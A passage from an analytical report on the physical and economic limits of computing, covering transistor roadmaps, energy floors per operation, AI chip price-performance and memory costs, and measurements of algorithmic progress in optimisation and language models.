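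Even this pace may be optimistic, because imec's dates have slipped. Its 2022 roadmap ended with A2 in 2036, and *CMOS goes 3D* (van Gerven, 2024) still gave that date. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive* describes a later version that moved A2 to 2039, and the 2026 roadmap puts it around 2041. A2 was 14 years away in 2022 and is now about 15 years away. The date for stacked pairs has slipped less, from about 2032 to 2033.

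Stacking a pair of transistors also saves area only once. After that, engineers have to shrink the pair or add more layers. In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, imec acknowledges that the industry is worried about how many generations the design can last. In response, it proposes a cell with two rows of stacked transistors that share a vertical connection.

### Channels three atoms thick

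A shorter gate needs a thinner channel, or it loses control of the current. Silicon becomes a poor conductor when it is only a few atoms thick, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. Some other materials naturally form smooth sheets. A layer of molybdenum disulfide, for example, is three atoms thick, or less than a nanometre, with a plane of molybdenum between two planes of sulfur. In *The promise of 2D materials for high-performance applications*, imec reports that transistors vary much less when the channel is one uniform layer, with no gaps or extra layers.

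For years, laboratories could make such transistors only one at a time or with large contacts. The contact between metal and an atom-thin film has a high resistance, so researchers made it bigger, which kept the transistors far apart. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented a way to overcome these limits at a conference in Honolulu. Their paper, credited to T. Schram of imec (VLSI Symposium, 2026), describes transistors of both types on a full-size 300-millimetre wafer, with gates 50 nanometres apart.

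The team built the transistors upside down to avoid depositing metal contacts on the fragile, atom-thin film. It made narrow trenches in the wafer, filled them with tungsten to serve as contacts, transferred the film onto them and put the gate on top. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026), the shortest channels were 28 nanometres long and 94 percent of the transistors worked, meaning that they carried at least 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. Both types switched off fully at zero gate voltage.

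The trial shows that factories can make atom-thin transistors at a realistic spacing. It does not yet show that the material allows higher density, because Intel's silicon transistors in 18A are just as close together and have shorter gates. Also, only 94 percent of the trial's transistors worked, which is far too few for a processor. If failures are independent, 54 percent of circuits with ten such transistors would work, and only 0.2 percent of circuits with 100. Almost no chips as simple as the 4004, which had 2,300 transistors, would work.

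Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer* lists other unsolved problems, including transferring films cleanly at factory speed and making low-resistance contacts. According to the article, the first uses will probably be modest circuits in the wiring layers or on the back of a chip. One industry roadmap gives 2034 for use in logic, and imec gives about 2041.

### Stacking whole chips

Manufacturers can also stack finished layers of circuits. In imec's CMOS 2.0 plan, only the densest logic in a processor would use the newest process, while memory and power circuits would sit on layers made with cheaper processes. Always Be Curious reports that imec expects memory density in the interposer, the piece of silicon under the chips that connects them, to rise from about 40 million bits per square millimetre to 300 million by the A2 process generation.

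Stacking four chips quadruples the number of transistors over the same area without changing the transistors themselves. This contradicts step three of the argument if "density" means transistors per square millimetre of the finished package. But the factory still has to make all four chips, so stacking does little to reduce the cost per transistor.

Heat is the other difficulty. Four stacked chips of 100 square millimetres, each using 100 watts, would give off 4 watts per square millimetre of the stack's footprint, almost five times as much as an H100, and heat from the inner layers has to pass through the outer ones. Stacking does save some energy, because data travels a shorter distance. Memory is easier to stack than logic because it gives off less heat. How many layers of logic engineers can stack depends mainly on how little energy each operation can use.

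### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit that might be zero or one has two possible states. Erasing it leaves one, which reduces its entropy, a measure of the number of possible states, by *k* ln 2, where *k* is now Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

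*E* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which is *kT* without the factor ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in their work.)

The bound applies only to erasing information. An AND gate erases some because it turns four possible combinations of inputs into two possible outputs. A NOT gate erases none because its input can be worked out from its output. In principle, a computer could avoid the minimum altogether by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Ordinary chips instead turn almost all the energy stored on a gate or wire into heat each time they discharge it.

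No ordinary chip could work at the bound of *kT* ln 2. Heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier *E* with a probability of about exp(−*E*/*kT*) at each attempt. If *E* is *kT* ln 2, this probability is one half, so the bit would be random. A barrier of 40 *kT*, or 1.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, reduces the probability to about 4 in a billion billion. Reliable switching therefore takes tens of times as much energy as the bound.

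An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, or 240 million times Landauer's bound. That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because each operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them.

### How much efficiency conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated a more useful limit. They considered chips that work like today's, with digital circuits that turn their stored energy into heat, and calculated the least energy needed for an operation on 4-bit numbers:

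energy = *N* × (*Q* + *C* × *L* × *V*²)

Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch and *Q* is the energy per switch. The rest is the energy used to charge a wire of length *L* and capacitance per metre *C* to voltage *V*.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors that switch, *N* | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch, *Q* | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J | 10<sup>−18</sup> J |
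| Wire capacitance, *C* | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> F/m | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> F/m |
| Wire length per switch, *L* | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, *V* | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest *N* comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch each time. The highest assumes ten times as much circuitry, all of which switches each time. In theory, the supply could be as low as 36 millivolts, but because of the 60-millivolt limit, that voltage could change a transistor's current only fourfold, which is too little for reliable logic.

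Using the geometric midpoint of each range gives 0.05 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule) for the switches and 0.06 for the wires. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges thousands of times, allowing for possible correlations between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. This energy is higher than the 0.11 femtojoules obtained by adding the two midpoint values because a high draw for either the switches or the wires is enough to raise the total.

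To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then needs at least 3.4 femtojoules, about 200 times less than the H100 uses. Within one standard deviation, that factor ranges from about 40 to 1,000. The estimate also depends on the assumption about bits. The H100's speed only doubles, rather than quadrupling, when it goes from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If each halving of the bits only doubled efficiency all the way down to 4 bits, 4-bit work could still become about 840 times more efficient.

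Other parts of the estimate are optimistic about future chips. It counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuit, while real programs use much of their energy moving data. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip and 5,000 for fetching one bit from separate memory. The lowest value in the table also assumes that wire capacitance per unit length improves tenfold, but it has not improved since at least 2007.

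Leakage turned out to matter little. The H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if each leaked as much as some older flat transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt at the leakage measured in one low-leakage fin transistor. Real processors fall between these figures because designers accept more leakage in return for speed.

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) are far less hopeful in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. Their review argues for neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells by storing and processing information in the same place. They put the minimum energy for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which would allow only a sevenfold improvement over the H100 on 16-bit work. They cite Ho and colleagues, among others, for this figure, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is about 30 times lower for 16-bit operations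 and almost 500 times lower for 4-bit ones.

The review's table of existing chips also casts doubt on a minimum as high as 100 femtojoules per operation. It lists Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip made with an ordinary 7 nm process, at 15 trillion operations per second per watt, or 67 femtojoules per operation. Loihi 2's operations differ from a GPU's, so a minimum means little unless it specifies the operation. The 100 femtojoule figure is not a physical limit, though it may fairly describe what current designs can reach when they have to move data.

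### Has Koomey's law slowed?

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that computations per joule double at a steady interval. Ho and colleagues report a doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Efficiency therefore grew about 100-fold per decade before 2000 and about 13-fold per decade afterward. The slowdown is consistent with the end of Dennard scaling.

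The evidence for a second slowdown is weak, although Katti and colleagues say the trend is now flattening again. GPUs doubled their efficiency on 32-bit arithmetic about every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023, the same rate as processors in general since 2000. Veedrac gives a rough estimate, obtained from an AI model, of a 2.9-fold gain in fixed-precision arithmetic from 2021 to 2025, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

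At 2.7 years per doubling, a 200-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, would take about 21 years. Conventional chips would therefore reach the central estimate of the floor around 2043, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 2037 to 2049. If the floor were 100 femtojoules for 16-bit work, they would reach it around 2030.

The minimum energy per operation also limits how much computing a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and about $3,000 to power for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At its peak rate, it would perform about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> 16-bit operations per dollar spent. If the chip were free and ran at the estimated minimum energy, a dollar's worth of electricity would buy 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 2,000 times as many. Hardware makes up most of the cost today, so the price of computing depends much more on what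 chips cost to make and sell than on the physical limit on energy use.

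## The performance and price of AI chips

General-purpose processors now gain only a few percent in single-core speed each year, but AI chips have kept improving quickly. Their average performance per dollar spent rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. Both kinds of chip use the same transistors, so most of the difference comes from the arithmetic that AI needs.

### Why neural networks suit chips with many simple units

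Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. The outputs of a layer don't depend on each other, so a chip can calculate them all at the same time. Amdahl's law therefore does little to limit the speedup from adding more arithmetic units.

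An ordinary processor uses many of its transistors to predict branches and keep several instructions in progress. A neural network has few branches, so designers can use those transistors for arithmetic instead. Graphics processors (GPUs) already worked this way, because drawing a picture means repeating the same calculation for millions of points. In a GPU, one instruction controls many arithmetic units, each working on different numbers.

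Instructions that do more work at once also save energy. In his talk *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, gives figures for an old 45 nm process. Fetching an instruction and its numbers takes about 30 picojoules, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores. The first ones could multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and add a third grid in one clock cycle, which is 64 multiplications, each with an addition (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Dally puts the arithmetic in a matrix instruction at 110 picojoules, and fetching still takes 30. If the instruction does 64 multiplications, each takes about 2.2 picojoules in total instead of 31.5.

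Neural networks also tolerate imprecise numbers, partly because each result is a sum of thousands of products, in which many small rounding errors cancel out. Chips can therefore use shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits.

### What a dollar buys

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars:

price-performance = Σ(operations per second × bits × chips sold) / Σ(price × chips sold)

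The analysis covers 24 kinds of chip, weighted by sales. The table shows five of its 12 quarters, with totals calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip. Price-performance is scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equals 1.

| Quarter | Spending (billions) | Price-performance | Computing sold (first quarter of 2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | $3.8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2024, second | $26.9 | 0.98 | 8 |
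| 2024, fourth | $38.5 | 1.29 | 14 |
| 2025, second | $42.9 | 1.96 | 24 |
| 2025, fourth | $60.1 | 2.33 | 40 |

Price-performance grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Fitting one exponential trend to this uneven series gives growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year.

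Export controls explain part of the flat stretch. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's price-performance, and it accounted for a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Without it, average price-performance that quarter would have been 8 percent higher.

Correcting for the length of the numbers that chips process makes a large difference to the measured gain in computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016. The H100 cost six times as much and performs about 52 times as many 16-bit operations per second, or about 8.7 times as many per dollar. The figure of 17 would be consistent with comparing 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100.

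Measured in the corrected unit, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. It therefore offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, an increase of 49 percent a year over nine years. This matches the recent trend partly by luck, because the growth rate depends on which two chips one compares.

The roughly 200-fold gain over the P100 also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. The closely related B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers but only 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each rate by its number of bits gives 56,000 and 36,000, and only the first is near 200 times the P100's figure of about 300. A buyer whose work needs 8-bit numbers therefore got about 23 times as much performance per dollar, an increase of 42 percent a year.

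Differences in pricing make companies' chips harder to compare. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the price-performance of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chip at cost, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent roughly $53 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, whereas buyers in the price-performance data spent $196 billion that year. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, and the component figure leaves out research and design, but stronger competition could still improve price-performance considerably without any better chips.

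### Why estimates of the trend differ

Estimates of how fast AI chips have improved range from a doubling every 2.3 years to one every 0.8 years. The slowest rate in the table comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), a data note from Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Chips | Operations counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
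| Rahman | over 170, from several companies | 16-bit, with matrix units treated separately | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit, using the fastest units on each chip | 62% | 1.43 years |
| The same, skipping zeros | the same 102 | as above, with half the weights set to zero | 73% | 1.27 years |
| "Huang's law" | 5 Nvidia chips or generations | the shortest numbers each chip can handle | 138% | 0.8 years |

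Del Sozzo and colleagues track the performance of ordinary arithmetic units until matrix units appear, then switch to matrix units, because the two compete for space on the chip. Their trend therefore includes the jump of 2016 and 2017, when 16-bit circuits and then matrix units raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Spread over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025, this jump adds about 14 percent a year, which explains most of the gap between the annual growth rates of 36 and 62 percent. The rest comes from the choice of chips, since little-used models count as much as Nvidia's in Rahman's data.

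The 73 percent rate includes the gain from a feature called sparsity. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but not every network can meet that condition. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, compares 16-bit operations in 2016 with 4-bit operations in 2024.

The gap between the two estimates is smaller for performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it grew 41 percent a year for 16-bit work, and they put Epoch AI's earlier estimate at 30 percent. They could not find prices for about a third of their chips. Their higher rates describe what Nvidia's customers got well, but using them as a forecast means assuming another jump like the one in 2017.

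### Gains that can be repeated and gains that cannot

Dally finds that Nvidia's B200 chip, from 2024, performs 5,000 times as many operations per second when running neural networks as an Nvidia chip from 2012. The factors come from his talk, and the doublings are calculated from them.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 | almost none |
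| Matrix units and similar instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | little |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 | yes, but slower |
| More silicon per chip | 2 | 1.0 | yes, at a higher cost |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | some |
| All five | 4,800 | 12.2 | |

Shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4 made chips more than eight times as fast, because the circuit that multiplies numbers shrinks faster than the numbers themselves. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Chips can work with so few values partly because each small group of numbers shares a scaling factor. Halving the length again would leave only four values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten numbers further.

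Matrix units are close to their limit because they have little overhead left to remove. In Dally's most efficient instruction, the arithmetic takes 160 picojoules and the overhead 30, so removing the overhead completely would save only 16 percent of the energy.

Nvidia also made room for AI arithmetic by cutting back other functions. Many scientific programs need 64-bit arithmetic, but the B300 has so few circuits for it that AMD's best chip of the same year is 63 times as fast at 64-bit work. The two chips are about equally fast with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia can free up little more space this way.

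Nvidia built the B200 from two pieces of silicon, each as large as a factory can print in a single exposure. Adding more pieces would make the whole chip faster, but each one adds cost and uses power, so price-performance would improve little. Dally's figures imply that power per chip has risen fourfold in 12 years. The B300 draws 1,100 watts, compared with 171 for Nvidia's first data-centre GPU in 2007.

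With only better manufacturing and more silicon, performance would have grown sixfold in 12 years, or 16 percent a year. This is close to a separate estimate by Epoch AI that raw operations per second grew around 20 percent a year, excluding the gains from matrix units and shorter numbers. The split between these gains is not exact, because matrix units also need transistors, which better manufacturing supplied.

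The most recent step, from the H100 to the B200, relied heavily on gains that are hard to repeat. An earlier version of the talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023), listed a 1,000-fold gain up to the H100. The B200 added another factor of five by halving the number of bits per number again, doubling the silicon and using a manufacturing process that was about 20 percent better.

Dally still expects hardware to become another ten times as efficient by using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data, but he gives no date. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions. Nvidia has an interest in the more hopeful view, but it also knows more about its unreleased designs. The breakdown of the gains supports the doubters' view, since about 70 percent of the doublings came from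 shorter numbers and matrix instructions.

### The memory bottleneck

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as its memory delivers numbers. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. HBM more than doubled the best memory bandwidth (data delivered per second), from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across all 102 chips, bandwidth doubled only every 3.4 years, while 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years.

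The effect is easiest to see when a language model writes text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read the model's weights from memory and use each one for a multiplication and an addition. The B200 reads 8 trillion bytes per second, which is 8 trillion 8-bit weights, enough for 16 trillion operations. The chip can perform about 5,000 trillion operations per second without skipping zeros, so a single conversation would use only 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

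Operators get around this by processing many conversations together, so that the chip uses each weight many times after reading it once. The B200 needs about 310 conversations at a time to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. By the same calculation, the P100 needed 26 with 16-bit weights. Shorter numbers also help, because each byte holds more of them, but there is little room to shorten them further. Each conversation also has its own stored context, which the chip must read separately.

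Price-performance has improved far more slowly for work limited by memory than in the headline figures. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by about 8 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about nine years.

Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of peak performance therefore grew about 1.8-fold. A forecast based on peak speed alone would have missed this gain, which may have come from software, memory or the way chips work together.

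### Memory prices in 2026

Memory has also become much more expensive. DRAM is the standard type of main memory and is used in HBM too. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold.

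The rise in DRAM contract prices is slowing. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reports that they rose about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40 percent in the third. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth in the fourth quarter, slowing to between 0 and 5 percent a quarter in the second half of 2027. Prices would then level off but not fall.

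Forecasts of DRAM supply differ. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. But the market research firm TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

HBM is the most expensive component of AI chips, so its price matters most. TrendForce expects the newest type, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. The B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory, or 2,160 gigabits. The same amount of HBM4 would cost $6,500 to $11,900, a quarter to almost half of what a whole H100 cost in 2025.

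TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending rises by half. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent in 2027. Such a fall would be surprising during a building boom, and the estimate dates from August, before price rises slowed, so the share for 2027 may be too high. Epoch AI's price-performance data stop at the end of 2025 and miss most of the rise in memory prices. Price-performance growth of 49 percent a year may not have continued through 2026.

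### Energy efficiency

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips estimates that energy efficiency grows roughly 40 percent a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since efficiency would double in 2.1 years at 40 percent annual growth, and a doubling time of 2.7 years implies 29 percent. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, or 32 percent more each year.

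Growth at data centres points to the higher rate. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI energy use* finds that the record for power capacity doubled every ten months over about the same period. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt rose 43 percent a year.

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of making AI 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Growth of 40 percent a year would give only a 29-fold gain. The target relies on better algorithms as well as better chips, so it is not a forecast for hardware alone.

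### Better chips or more chips?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are not yet in the sales data. If energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the electric power these chips need still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

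Most of the growth in computing has come from higher spending on hardware. The amount of computing sold per quarter rose 40-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, as spending rose 16-fold and price-performance rose 2.5-fold. Spending therefore accounted for 4.0 of the 5.3 doublings. Its share was smaller after 2023. If price-performance grew by 49 percent a year, spending had to grow by 68 percent a year for computing sold to grow 2.5-fold a year, so spending accounted for a little over half of that growth.

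The growth in computing power from Google's chips also came from both more chips and more powerful ones. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was only about 21 percent more powerful.

Spending matters even more for the largest AI models. The computing used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which Epoch AI attributes to using more chips at once, training for longer and using better chips. The first two raise the cost of training, which has grown 3.5-fold a year. The remaining growth, 1.4-fold a year, reflects cheaper computing and is close to the measured growth in price-performance. Higher spending thus accounts for nearly four fifths of the doublings in training compute.

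Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year while the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold, because the largest training run's share of that supply would double each year. A run that used 3 percent of the world's AI computing would need almost all of it five years later. If spending on training stopped rising, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year at current rates of hardware progress.

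## How fast algorithms have improved

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less work, so it benefits the user in the same way as a faster computer. Researchers compared the gains from algorithms and hardware long before anyone did so for AI, and the most quoted comparison comes from industrial planning.

### A production plan solved 43 million times faster

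Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the restrictions are weighted sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make, given its profit on each and its limits on labour, machines and materials.

PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by scientific advisers to the US president, cites an example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. One production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but in 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Speed therefore doubled 10 times through hardware, or once every 18 months, and 15.4 times through algorithms, or once every 12 months.

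The constraints in a linear program enclose a many-sided region of possible plans, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner and improves the plan at each step. Interior-point methods, which spread after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the inside of the region instead. According to 2015 slides by Gurobi, which sells optimisation software, interior-point methods "completely reset the bar" in the 1990s, and simplex methods unexpectedly kept pace.

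The 82 years given for the first result must be an estimate. Gurobi's slides describe what appears to be the same test, in which someone ran the 1988 version of the program CPLEX on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. If that computer was 1,000 times as fast as a 1988 machine, the old program would have needed about 30 days on it, which is feasible. The factor for algorithms can therefore come from running old and new software on the same computer, but the factor for hardware is a round estimate of how much faster processors had become.

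Even if the measurement is sound, it may not apply to other problems. The model was very large, with 401,640 restrictions and 1,584,000 variables, and better algorithms usually save the most time on large problems. A planner in 1988 would have built a smaller model, which the old software could have handled better. Grötschel's case shows that algorithms can improve much faster than hardware, but one model is not enough to tell how often this happens, even within linear programming.

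### Wider surveys

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new software on many problems and found that computers had become about 20 times as fast at this work over the two decades. Algorithms for linear programming had improved about 9-fold, and those for mixed-integer programming about 50-fold. Mixed-integer problems are harder because some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send.

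Speedups vary widely around these averages, and Koch and colleagues think the averages considerably understate the progress. Today's software can solve in seconds some problems that the old programs could not solve in any reasonable time. The averages leave these problems out because there is no old solution time to compare with the new one.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming, some kinds of machine learning, and SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Most of the algorithmic gains came from a series of small improvements that added up fairly smoothly over the years.

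The table makes these results comparable by dividing the doublings due to algorithms by those due to hardware. The ratio in Grace's row is correct only if the percentages compare rates of growth.

| Study | Problems | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithm doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | one linear program, 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 1.5 |
| Koch and colleagues | linear programs, 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 0.7 |
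| Koch and colleagues | mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 1.3 |
| Grace | six fields | – | – | 0.5 to 1.0 |

The ratios vary less than the raw factors, but the fields in such studies are not a random sample. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, points out that mixed-integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much. Progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent and harder to measure.

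A fairer sample would include less celebrated algorithms. Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to build one in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, covering 113 families of algorithms, each solving one kind of problem. They used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to find when each improvement appeared. In their research brief, Thompson and Sherry (2022) criticize earlier claims for often relying on poor data or a narrow set of problems.

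They measure an algorithm by the number of steps it needs in the worst case, as a function of the problem's size *n*. For example, a simple method for sorting a list compares every item with every other, which takes about *n*² steps. A better method sorts short pieces of the list and merges them, which takes about *n* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps.

| Items to sort | Steps, simple method | Steps, better method | Gain |
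|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100× |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× |
| 1 billion | 10<sup>18</sup> | 30 billion | 33 million× |

The same discovery gives one user a 100-fold improvement and another a 33-million-fold improvement, depending on the size of their problems, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated problem size.

About half of the 113 algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to change what people could use them for. On problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 percent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware. Some of the families that are no longer improving cannot get much better. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method that sorts *n* items by comparing them can do fundamentally better than *n* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps.

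Counting an algorithm's steps in the worst case misses much of the progress that users see. The usual forms of the simplex method can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but they are fast in practice. Two decades of better software have made them faster without changing the worst case. Sherry and Thompson's survey may therefore understate practical gains, but it is still the best evidence against assuming that any given algorithm will keep improving.

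### Holding performance fixed

Sorting has a clear end point, but AI systems vary in accuracy, and new ones usually use more computing and perform better at the same time. To separate these two changes, researchers choose one level of performance and track how much computing developers need to reach it over time. OpenAI described this approach when it announced a study by two of its researchers.

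In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest by classifying the ImageNet photographs far better than its rivals. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP needed to train later networks to the same accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while a doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only an 11-fold gain.

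The method doesn't require anyone to define a unit of intelligence, but its result depends on the target. Pilz, Heim and Brown used a target of 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, well above AlexNet's level. Their rate, with the computing needed halving every nine months, would amount to about a 650-fold gain over the same seven years. A fixed target also becomes less interesting over time. By 2019 nobody needed a network as weak as AlexNet, and a technique that saves a lot of computing at that level may save more or less at a level people care about.

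Language models present another difficulty, because few developers train a new model to match an old one exactly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, dealt with this by fitting a curve to more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. Their full equation treats the size of the model and the amount of training text separately, but a simplified version shows the idea:

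loss = *E* + *A* / (*g*<sup>*t*</sup> × *C*)<sup>*a*</sup>

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *C* is the computing used in training, *t* is the number of years since the start of the data, and *g* is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and *A* and *a* describe how quickly the rest shrinks. With enough models of different sizes and dates, a statistical fit can find the value of *g* that best explains why later models predict text better than earlier ones trained with the same computing.

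The computing needed for a fixed level of loss halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. The 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, and the difference compounds. Over five years, the computing needed falls by a factor of 180 with an 8-month halving time, about 4,100 with 5 months, and only 20 with 14 months.

### The Rosetta Stone study

Predicting text well is only part of what people want from a model. Benchmarks measure more useful abilities, but each one covers a limited range of difficulty. Two good models may both score almost 100 percent on an easy test, and two weak ones may both score zero on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

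score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is now the capability of the model and *D* the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ, which is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

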